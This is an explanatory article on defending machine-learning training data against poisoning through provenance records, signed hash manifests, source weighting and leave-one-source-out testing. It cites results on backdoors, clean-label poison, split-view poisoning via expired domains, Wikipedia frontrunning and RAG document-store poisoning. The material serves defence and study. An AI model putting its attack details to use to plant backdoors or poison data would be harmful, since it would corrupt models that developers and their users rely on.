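# Defending against poisoned training data by checking where it came from and weighting its features and records

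## What data poisoning is and what a defender can measure

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training records so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the earliest known attack dates from 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters came next. Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, imagine a firm that wants to block a competitor's promotional emails. The firm sends large amounts of spam containing the competitor's name, the filter learns to associate that name with spam, and the competitor's genuine emails go to the junk folder.

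Data poisoning is possible because few developers collect all their own data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes three routes for an attacker. An outsider can put material on the web for a scraper to pick up, send it directly to a system that learns from its users, or take part in federated learning, in which many people's devices jointly train a shared model.

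Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than 24 hours after release, because users had taught it offensive statements. NIST also records mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and an attack on VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, where someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family until the service misclassified it. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders sent them.

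One type of defence works on the data itself. The defender checks each record's provenance, meaning where it came from, who supplied it and what has happened to it since. The defender then gives suspicious sources, features or records less weight in training, or none.

### Records, losses and weights

In supervised training a developer starts from a collection of records, each with some features and a label. For an email the features might be word counts and the sender's domain, and the label "spam" or "not spam". The model has adjustable parameters, written $\theta$. For record $i$, the loss $f_i(\theta)$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $N$ records:

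$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\theta)$$

Every record counts equally here. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, give the more general form, in which each record has its own weight $w_i$:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Setting every weight to $1/N$ gives ordinary training. Setting a single $w_i$ to zero deletes that record's term from the sum, which has the same effect as removing the record before training, apart from random variation between runs. Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights because pushing a model to do badly on a record tends to make training unstable.

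Suppose a model is a single number, and its loss on each record is the squared distance between that number and the reported value. Nine honest suppliers report 10 and an attacker reports 110. With equal weights, the best fit is the mean, 20. Giving the attacker's record a tenth of the weight of the others lowers the fit to about 11.1, and giving it zero weight lowers it to 10. But if the 110 were instead a true reading of a rare event, giving it zero weight would discard the only record of that event.

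A linear model multiplies each feature value by its own weight and adds the results, so a feature weight of zero makes the model ignore that feature in every record. A defender can weight both features and records, and can also weight the features inside a separate poison detector.

### What attackers want, and whether accuracy gives them away

Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall. Researchers call these attacks indiscriminate attacks, or availability attacks, because a bad enough model is unusable. They are the easiest to notice because, as NIST observes, the usual performance measures generally reveal them.

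A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest of its behaviour. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. To plant and use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to both the training data and the inputs given to the finished model.

Test accuracy is almost useless for detecting targeted or backdoor attacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a targeted attack with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack succeeded in 95 to 100% of trials, while the models still classified about 94.6% of ordinary test images correctly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, found a similar pattern with backdoors. They trained classifiers on backdoored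 CIFAR-10 data after removing images at random, which left much of the poison in place. The attacks worked 94% of the time on average. Accuracy on clean images was 94.6%, compared with 95.0% for models trained on the original clean data, a gap few developers would investigate.

### Where the poison leaves a trace

Attackers also differ in what they can alter. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) models this with two budgets, one for changes to features and one for changes to labels. In label flipping, the feature budget is zero, so the attacker changes only labels. Clean-label poison is the reverse, a record with a correct label and normal-looking content. It suits an attacker who cannot control labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus tools assign its label.

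Label flipping leaves a trace in the label. For example, a picture of a dog is labeled "parrot" while similar pictures in the dataset are labeled "dog". Flipping is crude, and an attacker may have to flip a large share of the dataset's labels to lower overall accuracy. The original form of backdoor poisoning leaves a trace in both the image and the label, because the attacker adds a visible patch to the image and also mislabels it.

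Clean-label poison alters a record's features but leaves its label intact, so only the features can reveal it. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poison. Statistical tests have a better chance than people do, because a record has to be unusual in some respect to corrupt the model. A smaller alteration is harder to detect, but it also affects the model less. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than backdoors whose labels the attacker controls.

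That trade-off helps the defender but guarantees nothing. NIST reports a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender assumes something about the attack. Some poison may also leave no usable trace in the content. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned text that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They concluded that defenders need to combine provenance with audits of whole datasets and of the trained model.

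Provenance is the only trace that every poisoned record has, because somebody supplied each one. It helps a defender only if someone recorded the supplier, and a record from an unknown supplier is usually not poisoned.

### What each side controls and knows

The defences in question assume an attacker who can tamper with data but not with the training itself. (A developer who hands the whole training job to an untrusted contractor has a different problem, and cleaning the data will not solve it.) Within that limit the attacker may control:

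- some records, as one contributor among many does;
- some sources, a source being the device, account, contributor or website that supplied a group of records. An attacker can open accounts, or buy expired web domains that a dataset still points to;
- some features. A spammer chooses every word of an email but cannot easily change how long the sending domain has existed.

Each of these has a manipulation cost, which is what the attacker must spend to change a feature or supply a record. The attacker doesn't need to poison much data. Many of the image attacks above poison 1% of the training set, and a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a language model.

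The attacker's knowledge matters as much, because an adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes the poison to pass it. Cina and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few researchers had tested poisoning defences against such attackers. A good score against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore best read as an upper bound on how well the defence would do against an adaptive attacker.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists four things a defender may or may not have: access to the training data, a separate set of clean records, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. For weighting and filtering, it matters most whether the defender has provenance for the records or a verified set, which is a small group of records that someone has independently confirmed as clean or poisoned. A defender with neither has only the data and a guess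 about how poison tends to look.

Defences that rely on a small set of verified data differ widely in how much they need. Han and colleagues use 22 verified images, two of them confirmed poison, whereas De-Pois, an earlier defence they discuss, assumes 10,000. Yang and colleagues ask for 30 clean images per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for a dataset with 200 classes. Most of these defenders don't know whether an attack has happened, how many records it involved or what it was for.

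### Counting what a defence catches and what it costs

Take 1,000 records, 50 of them poisoned, and a defence that flags 83.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned records that the defence flags (45 of 50, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of clean records that it flags (38 of 950, or 4%). Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned (45 of 83, or 54%), so nearly half of the records a defence flags can be clean even when its false-positive rate is only 4%.

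Precision gets worse as poison gets rarer. If 50 poisoned records sit among 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same recall and false-positive rate give 45 correct flags and 398 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 10%. With $r$ for recall, $q$ for the false-positive rate and $p$ for the poisoned share of the data:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + q(1-p)}$$

Papers do not always use these terms the same way, and the resulting figures can differ widely. In one test, Han and colleagues removed about 897 images, of which 480 were poisoned. They report false positives as a share of the removed images, which gives 46%. The definition used above, a share of all clean images, gives 0.8%.

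Recall also depends on the attack, so a single recall figure means little unless the attack is named. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a detector called PSBD caught every poisoned CIFAR-10 image from one backdoor attack but only 0.2% of those from another.

These counts don't show whether the attack still works. To find out, the defender has to train a model on the cleaned data and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In a backdoor attack, each test input containing the trigger is an attempt, so there can be thousands, but in a targeted attack each attempt is a whole poisoned dataset with a newly trained model. Han and colleagues used 20 targeted attempts per setting, so each success changes the rate by five percentage points and small differences mean little.

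Attack success need not track recall closely. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger image set, Han and colleagues found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, yet the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%, or from six successes to two. This fits their suggestion that the attack needs most of the poisoned images to stay in the training data, but a difference of four successes hardly proves it.

A defender wants to stop the attack, keep the model accurate and discard little clean data. Han and colleagues say a defence should meet all three requirements together. The requirements conflict, because removing most of the dataset may well stop the attack but also discards clean data. The test with 897 removals shows why attack success alone is not enough to judge a defence. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, and EPIC, a defence that uses no verified records, both cut attack success to 5%. But EPIC removed about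 20,174 of the 50,000 images and caught only roughly 60 of the 500 poisoned ones, whereas deleting 40% of the images at random would have caught about 200.

Accuracy fell from 94.9% with no defence to 89.9% under SAGE and 87.9% under EPIC. Another defence in the same test removed only 225 images and still ended at 90.1%, so the lost data may not explain much of SAGE's drop, and something else about the retraining probably differed.

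Averages can also hide how much clean data is lost from a single class. In one CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, the false-positive rate was 2.4% over the whole dataset. Their method removes records only from classes it flags as suspicious, and here it flagged only the class under attack, so that class lost around 1,200 of its 4,500 clean images, more than a quarter. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, overall accuracy after cleaning matched what perfect removal of the poison would have given, but accuracy on the attacked class was 3.6 points lower.

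A defender first checks that the data is what its source published, which requires no theory of what poison looks like. The defender can then train with and without a source's data to see what it contributes, and weight the source by its reputation and by how its records behave. The next step is to choose features, partly by how hard they are to fake, and to weight individual records, at first with nothing verified and then with a few verified examples. The defender then has to set a cut-off and count the legitimate data it removes. Web and crowdsourced text for language models comes last, because the defender has to do all of this for a very large number of documents, many of them from people nobody can identify.

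## Checking that the data is what its source published

Some poisoning happens after a publisher has finished a dataset. An intruder can alter files on a storage server, someone can tamper with a download in transit, or a website's owner can replace an image at a URL that the dataset lists. A defender who can compare the files received with the files published will find every such change, even if the new content looks ordinary.

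### The procedure in order

The publisher first records where each file came from. *Utilizing Data Provenance to Defend Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Sultana, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an Intel patent application, lists what to record for images from street cameras. Each entry gives the time and place, the device and the software it ran, and the person, sensor or program responsible. Labeling gets its own entry because different machines may take the picture and label it, and an attacker could compromise either.

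Next the publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a hash of 64 characters, whatever the file's length. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" the hash begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins ef537f25. Nobody has published a practical way to alter or replace a file while keeping its SHA-256 hash.

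The list of files, origins and hashes is called a manifest. The publisher has to sign it, because otherwise an intruder who can replace a file can replace its hash too. The publisher has two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives out. Software creates a digital signature from the private key and the manifest's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, vouches that the public key belongs to the named publisher.

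Developers usually change files before training on them. They resize images, strip formatting from text and merge datasets, and each change produces a file with a new hash. Whoever makes the change therefore logs it, adds the new hash with a pointer to the old entry, and signs the result. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping this log in an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot edit earlier ones.

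Just before training, the developer checks the manifest's signature, recomputes every hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. A check at download is not enough, because an intruder may alter the files while they are in storage. If the training database fails its certificate check, the NSA advises developers to abort the run and audit the whole database.

Suppose a publisher releases three emails, each stored in one file with its label. (The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters.)

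| File | Supplier | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | Office A | 7c41 | 7c41 |
| 002 | Office B | e09b | 53fa |
| 003 | Office B | 1d86 | 1d86 |

Someone with access to the server has changed the label on email 002 from "spam" to "not spam". The hash covers the label as well as the text, so it no longer matches the one in the manifest, and the developer discards the file or fetches a fresh copy. If the intruder also writes the altered file's hash, 53fa, into the manifest, all three files match but the signature check fails, because the manifest is no longer the one the publisher signed. The intruder would need the publisher's private key to get past both checks.

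But if Office B had mislabeled email 002 on purpose before the publisher made the manifest, every hash would still match, the signature would be valid, and the poisoned record would go into training.

### Microsoft's design for data, software and models

The fullest design for this procedure comes from Microsoft Research. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe a system named VAMP, which they adapted from an earlier one for authenticating photographs, audio and video. They observe that people copy training data widely but authenticate it weakly, rarely with more than an MD5 hash on a website. (MD5 is an older hash function, and researchers can build pairs of different files that share an MD5 hash.)

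According to Stokes and colleagues, such a system has to protect the datasets, the software and the finished model. Each dataset needs a manifest that ties its description to both the data and the labels. The software includes source code, packages and the containers that training runs in, and it needs protection because an attacker who can alter the training program does not need to touch the data. The finished model needs protection because someone could change its parameters after training. A developer can also protect the data used to test the model.

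The manifest holds an identifier for the object, the location of a master copy, the hashes, and pointers to the manifests of whatever the object was made from. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, for example, the new model's manifest points to the old model's. A user can follow these pointers to trace a model back to the datasets and code used to make it.

The manifests come with tools for writing them, a database that stores them and a ledger that records when each one arrived. The ledger preserves the order in which objects were published, which a signature cannot do because its date comes from the signer's own clock, and an attacker may have set that clock to the wrong time.

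Some requirements come from how developers train models. Many standard datasets are plain text files, and inserting a manifest would break the code that reads them, so Stokes and colleagues allow the manifest to be a separate file, such as *training.csv.man* for *training.csv*. Large datasets need a hash for each chunk. Deep-learning programs also read records in small groups (minibatches), and developers try several sizes. Rechecking each minibatch during training would require the publisher to compute hashes for every size a developer might choose.

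VAMP is implemented as a web service on Microsoft's cloud, but Stokes and colleagues report no experiment testing it on poisoned data and no measurement of the overhead its checks add for a training set. In the 2021 version of the paper, they also assume that the operating systems, the service, the database, the software tools and the certificate authorities are all secure, so the design does not cover a stolen signing key.

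The VAMP paper contrasts its method with statistical detectors, which produce both false positives and false negatives. The contrast holds for tampering, because a hash comparison detects every change. But statistical detectors also look for poison that was already in the data when the publisher signed it, which VAMP does not do.

### When the dataset is a list of addresses

All of this assumes that the publisher distributes the files. Many of the largest image datasets contain only web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the pictures. Each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list.

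Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined what can happen in between. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and serve new content at the old addresses. The publisher saw one picture and the developer receives another, so they named the attack split-view poisoning. They studied ten datasets, of which these are five:

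| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

A buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of that dataset's images without changing the captions, then trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of attempts. The 1,000 images needed suitable captions, so an attacker could not simply buy the cheapest domains, but Carlini and colleagues found enough suitable images on domains that cost $1,000 in total.

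Older datasets are more exposed, but new ones are also at risk. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release anyone could already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. A publisher has to hash each image when collecting it, because the image may change before release.

Carlini and colleagues also bought some of the expired domains and monitored the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets that an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned. They searched for signs that anyone had already done this and found none. The one domain in CC-3M that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

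### What the hash check costs

To prevent split-view poisoning, the publisher adds a SHA-256 hash of each picture to the list, and the download program discards any picture whose hash differs. This stops the attack completely, provided the publisher computed the hash before the attacker took over the picture's address.

Checking hashes also discards a lot of legitimate data. Websites resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, or upload sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files from 2018 and downloaded the images from the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash.

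Carlini and colleagues did not sort those 1.8 million changed images by cause. They found no attack, which is consistent with all the changes being innocent. If they were, the hash check has a false-positive rate of 62% among the surviving images. A developer who applied the check would train on a third of the original dataset.

Much of the change may come early in those five years. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with a download from August 2022. They had not kept the original files, so they checked whether the pictures looked alike, which is a looser test than comparing hashes. By that test, 183 million of about 408 million images had changed, and a hash check would presumably have rejected at least those.

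A more forgiving check compares perceptual hashes, codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. COYO-700M includes these hashes. The check would save most of the legitimate images, but an attacker can craft a different picture with the same perceptual hash. A developer who needs both security and the full dataset has to keep a copy of the original files, which the costs and legal problems had prevented.

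### Who checks hashes

Before Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, only two of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with cryptographic hashes of the images, and almost nobody used them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could check the hashes, and for PubFig the user had to run the check separately.

After the warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The six were CC-3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they had seen. The check is optional, so it protects only developers who turn it on. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper, including one from the makers of the Falcon language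 models, did not include hashes.

Those counts run to 2024. In May 2025 the NSA was still advising publishers to attach hashes and developers to check them at download, which suggests that the practice was not yet routine. A developer can find out whether a particular dataset can be checked this way by looking in its index for a column of hashes of the images themselves. One release of LAION-5B included hashes of each image's address and caption, which can't show whether the image has changed.

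### Edits timed before a snapshot

Some datasets have no original version to compare against. Wikipedia changes constantly, and developers train on the complete copies it publishes twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but an edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues called exploiting this "frontrunning". They found that the copying followed a published schedule and a fixed order, so an attacker could estimate when a given article would be copied.

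The researchers made no edits. They estimated from the timing of past copies and corrections that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They call the English figure conservative, but also say that limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep a real attacker below it.

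Hashing does not help here, because the poisoned article is what Wikipedia published. The defence has to make the attacker's edit survive for longer before it counts. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over a period $T$, and editors needed a time $\Delta$ to find a bad edit, the share of articles protected from an edit at a random moment would be

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

That is about 90% when $\Delta$ is 2.5 hours, the average for English Wikipedia, and $T$ is 24 hours. The estimate assumes the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

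Wikipedia could instead hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding copies for a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of bad edits undone from 50% to 90%. Both methods depend on an editor recognising the edit as bad. An edit that reads normally to a person but affects a model would get through, as clean-label poison does in images.

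### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is the NSA document, which the agency wrote with CISA and the FBI, also in the US, and with cybersecurity agencies in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Besides the steps above, the agencies ask publishers to periodically download their own listed content again and remove or review anything that has changed. They also want signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. They say developers should seek a formal certificate from anyone who supplies data or a model, stating that the data or model contains no data known to be compromised.

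NSA concedes that text and images crawled from the open web have no original version to hash and no trusted editor. It suggests relying on material that appears on many independent sites, and advises organisations that cannot check crawled data not to use it for now.

*NIST SP 800-218A*, a secure-development standard for generative AI, includes a practice devoted to training data. Developers should analyze the data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use, and track its provenance "when known". That qualification is realistic, but it leaves out records of unknown origin, which most need checking.

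NIST is preparing more specific rules, which were unfinished as of October 2026. In a January 2026 outline for organisations that use predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed controls including provenance, component authenticity and restricting inputs to trusted sources, and planned to finish the series in 2027. By October 2026 it had renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use.

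*Data Provenance*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends hashes, signatures, certificates and document watermarks. It also suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation counts and institutional affiliation. Much of this advice comes from the websites of companies in the field, and RAND gives no test results.

Little of this guidance is based on measurements of how well defences detect poisoned data. NSA's figures for web-scale data come from Carlini and colleagues, and they show how easy the attacks are by giving their price and the share of a dataset they could poison. The guidance gives no recall or false-positive rate for any defence, and it describes filtering out malicious data at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor". Hashing and signing don't need a detection rate to justify them, because any change to a file changes its hash. But the agencies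 do not estimate how much poisoned data comes from tampering and how much from suppliers whose files would pass every check, so a developer cannot tell how much of the problem the recommended controls remove.

The NSA also doesn't mention the 62% loss in CC-3M. It tells developers to discard any data that fails the hash check, but doesn't warn them how much they may lose.

### What a valid signature leaves open

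A valid signature shows who sent the data and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the data is harmless. A compromised camera can put a valid signature on a doctored image, and a contributor with a genuine account can sign a poisoned document. Sultana and colleagues accept this, and their design removes every record that lacks authenticated provenance, then scores the rest partly by the reputation of their source. They present simulations in which backdoor attacks succeed, but give no figure for how many the design would have stopped.

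Yingyan He's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026) measures what a hash manifest achieves in a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The system uses retrieval, meaning that software looks up relevant passages in a document store and gives them to a language model along with the question. The attacker poisons the document store, not the model's training data. The results therefore don't directly apply to poisoned training data, but they show how a manifest performs when new documents keep arriving.

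The manifest held the name, source and SHA-256 hash of each official document. A filter raised the rank of passages from documents in the manifest and lowered the rank of all others. The attack added 360 documents aimed at 72 questions, and each question was asked three times.

Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 15.7% of answers, and 42% of answers to the poisoned questions were correct. With the filter, the attack succeeded in 2.3% of answers, and 86% of answers were correct. In a separate run with the filter and two other defences, none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the attacker's documents.

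An alternative defence compared each answer with the evidence it cited. It also reduced attack success, to 4.6%, but mainly by refusing to answer 72% of the poisoned questions.

The filter did not check what a document said, so rewriting the poison to look more relevant did not get it through. Attacks still succeeded in five of 216 answers, none of which cited the attacker's passages. LightRAG, the software under test, also builds a network of entities and relations from every document it takes in, and writes short descriptions of them. The filter did not cover these descriptions, which carry no record of which document they came from. For two such questions from a later run, Yingyan He inspected the material given to the model and found the false claim in the descriptions every time.

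The main test could not show whether the provenance rule would reject legitimate documents, because every genuine document was in the manifest. Yingyan He therefore added a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety rules, along with 20 questions whose answers depend on it. The system answered 3 of the 20 correctly without the amendment, 17 when the amendment was present but not listed in the manifest, and 16 when it was listed.

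The filter had no apparent downside, even though it blocked the amendment's passages along with the attacker's. The amendment's wording still reached the model through the unfiltered descriptions in 14 of the 16 questions where it could be traced. If a developer filtered the descriptions too, the remaining poison would probably disappear, but the answers that depend on the amendment might well disappear too.

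Training only on registered data excludes records from unknown attackers, but also those from every honest newcomer. Records from either group can still get in through derived material, such as summaries or translations, if nobody logs where it came from. Yingyan He recommends that organisations admit new documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process before indexing. Somebody then has to decide whether a new source deserves admission, which can't be determined from its signature.

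## Testing each source by training with and without its data

A developer who doesn't know whether to trust a source can train one model with its data and another without it, then compare their accuracy on verified records. If the model trained without the data is more accurate, the developer leaves the data out.

### One record at a time

The idea comes from spam filtering. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new email before the filter learns from it:

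1. From the mail already collected, draw 20 emails for training and 50 for checking, half of them spam.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many more of the 50 emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this five times with fresh draws and average the counts. If the average is high, reject the new email.

RONI was tested on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, against spam stuffed with ordinary words to make the filter block legitimate mail. On average, each attack email made the filter stop recognising at least 6.8 of the roughly 25 legitimate emails in the check set, while each ordinary spam email made it stop recognising at most 4.4. A cut-off between those numbers caught every attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. But the test was small. If RONI actually rejected 2.5% of ordinary spam emails, about one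 test in 20 of this size would still show no rejections. The 120 emails were all spam, so the test did not measure how often RONI rejects legitimate mail.

RONI failed against attack emails aimed at one particular future message, because the damage did not appear in the 50 emails used for checking.

The small training set also helped, since each suspect email was one of only 21. In a full training set, one record usually has no noticeable effect. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 50 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They could remove up to half of the training data at random without changing the model's wrong answer on the attacked image, so removing a single poisoned image would not change it either.

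Suppose again that a model is just the mean of the readings it receives. Twelve suppliers send 100 readings each. Ten are honest and report 10, and two are attackers and report 110. The mean is 26.67. Removing one poisoned reading lowers it to 26.60, which is easy to miss, but removing all 100 readings from one attacker lowers it to 19.09.

Testing records one at a time also takes a lot of compute, because each record needs at least one training run. That is feasible for a filter that learns from 21 emails but not for a neural network that learns from a million images.

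### Grouping records by where they came from

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM applied the same test to whole sources in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They had sensor networks in mind. They assume that an attacker controls some but not all of the sources and cannot fake which source a record came from.

The developer first chooses a provenance feature to group the records by, such as the device, the user account or the firmware version. *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance*, IBM's patent application for the method (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), also lists location, the annotator and any software that processed the record. The feature must be hard for the attacker to change. Someone who feeds false card transactions to a fraud detector can misreport many details of a purchase but not the account it is posted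 to, so the account is a good choice. The groups should also match the way an attacker would get in, so that the poison is concentrated in a few of them.

With a verified set, the procedure is:

1. Group the unverified records by the chosen feature.
2. Train a model on all the unverified records.
3. Leave out one group and train another model on the rest.
4. Test both models on the verified set. If the model without the group is more accurate, remove that group permanently.
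5. Repeat with the next group, using whatever records remain.

Let $S$ be the records still in use, $G_j$ the group from source $j$, and $A_V(S)$ the accuracy on the verified set $V$ of a model trained on $S$. The developer removes $G_j$ if

$$A_V(S \setminus G_j) > A_V(S)$$

Baracaldo and colleagues count $k$ retrainings for $k$ sources, so the developer needs $k+1$ training runs including the initial model. Removing a source requires no extra run, because the model already trained without it becomes the new basis for comparison. For 1,200 records from 12 devices, this means 13 runs, while RONI would need at least 1,200.

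### When nothing is verified

Some developers have no verified records, perhaps because checking them costs too much or takes too long. They have to test the models on the same untrusted data:

1. Group the records, then put a random half of each group into the training data and the other half into the evaluation data.
2. Train one model on all the training data and another without one group.
3. Test both models on the evaluation data, leaving out that group's records there as well.
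4. If the model without the group is more accurate, remove the group from both halves.
5. After testing every group, recombine the halves and train the final model.

This takes $k+2$ training runs, all but the last on half the data. (The 2017 pseudocode contains an apparent misprint at step 4. It deletes every other source's evaluation data and keeps the suspect's.)

Step 3 stops a source from influencing its own test. To demonstrate this, Baracaldo and colleagues generated 200 legitimate records, each with one feature, $x$, and a label of 0 or 1. Label 1 becomes more likely as $x$ rises, and the two labels are equally likely at $x = 0$, so a good model puts its boundary there. A compromised source then adds 30 records labeled 0, ten of them at $x = 10$ and twenty at $x = 1$. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that here amounts to choosing a boundary, with these results:

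| Training data | Boundary | Accuracy with the source's records in the evaluation data | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 2.84 | 82% | 82% |
| Compromised source removed | −0.20 | 78% | 93% |

The poison moves the boundary to 2.84. The model gives label 0 to everything below that, including the poisoned records at $x = 1$, and the evaluation counts those answers as correct because the records are labeled 0. When the developer removes the source from training, the boundary returns almost to zero and the model's answers on the same records count as mistakes. Measured accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, so the developer keeps the poison. If the developer also removes the source's records from the evaluation data, accuracy rises to 93%, which shows that the source is harmful. The developer needs provenance to do this, because it links the source's training records to its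 evaluation records.

### The 2017 results

The 2017 experiments covered only the version with a verified set. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that send data to a support vector machine, a type of classifier. All the poison came from compromised devices, which sent nothing else. In the main test, the data had two features and two classes, and the poison lowered accuracy by 20% on average.

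The original paper gives the training set as 1,000 records, 200 of them poisoned, from ten honest devices and two compromised ones. A 2018 follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, describes the same design as 1,000 legitimate records plus 200 poisoned ones. The follow-up's figures fit the design better, since every device is supposed to send the same number of records and these work out to 100 each.

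The defence needed at least 120 verified records to do better than no defence. With 280, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on the legitimate records alone. RONI did poorly even with larger verified sets. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the training set had 120 records, 20 of them poisoned. The defence helped a lot with 90 verified records and was close to perfect with 150.

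These are large verified sets. In the digit test, the developer had to verify more records than there were untrusted records to check. In the main test, the 280 clean records, with two features each, might be enough to train a good model on their own. Baracaldo and colleagues don't report how well a model trained only on those records would perform, so it isn't clear how much better it was to filter the untrusted records than to discard them all.

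The verified records must also be clean. Han and colleagues cite a study in which five other defences that relied on a clean set all collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. An accuracy comparison should be less fragile, because one bad record among 280 can change the score by at most 0.36 percentage points, but the differences in accuracy between models can also be small.

Baracaldo and colleagues then varied the share of compromised devices. With 50 records per device, average accuracy was:

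| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Removing sources | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 92.4% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

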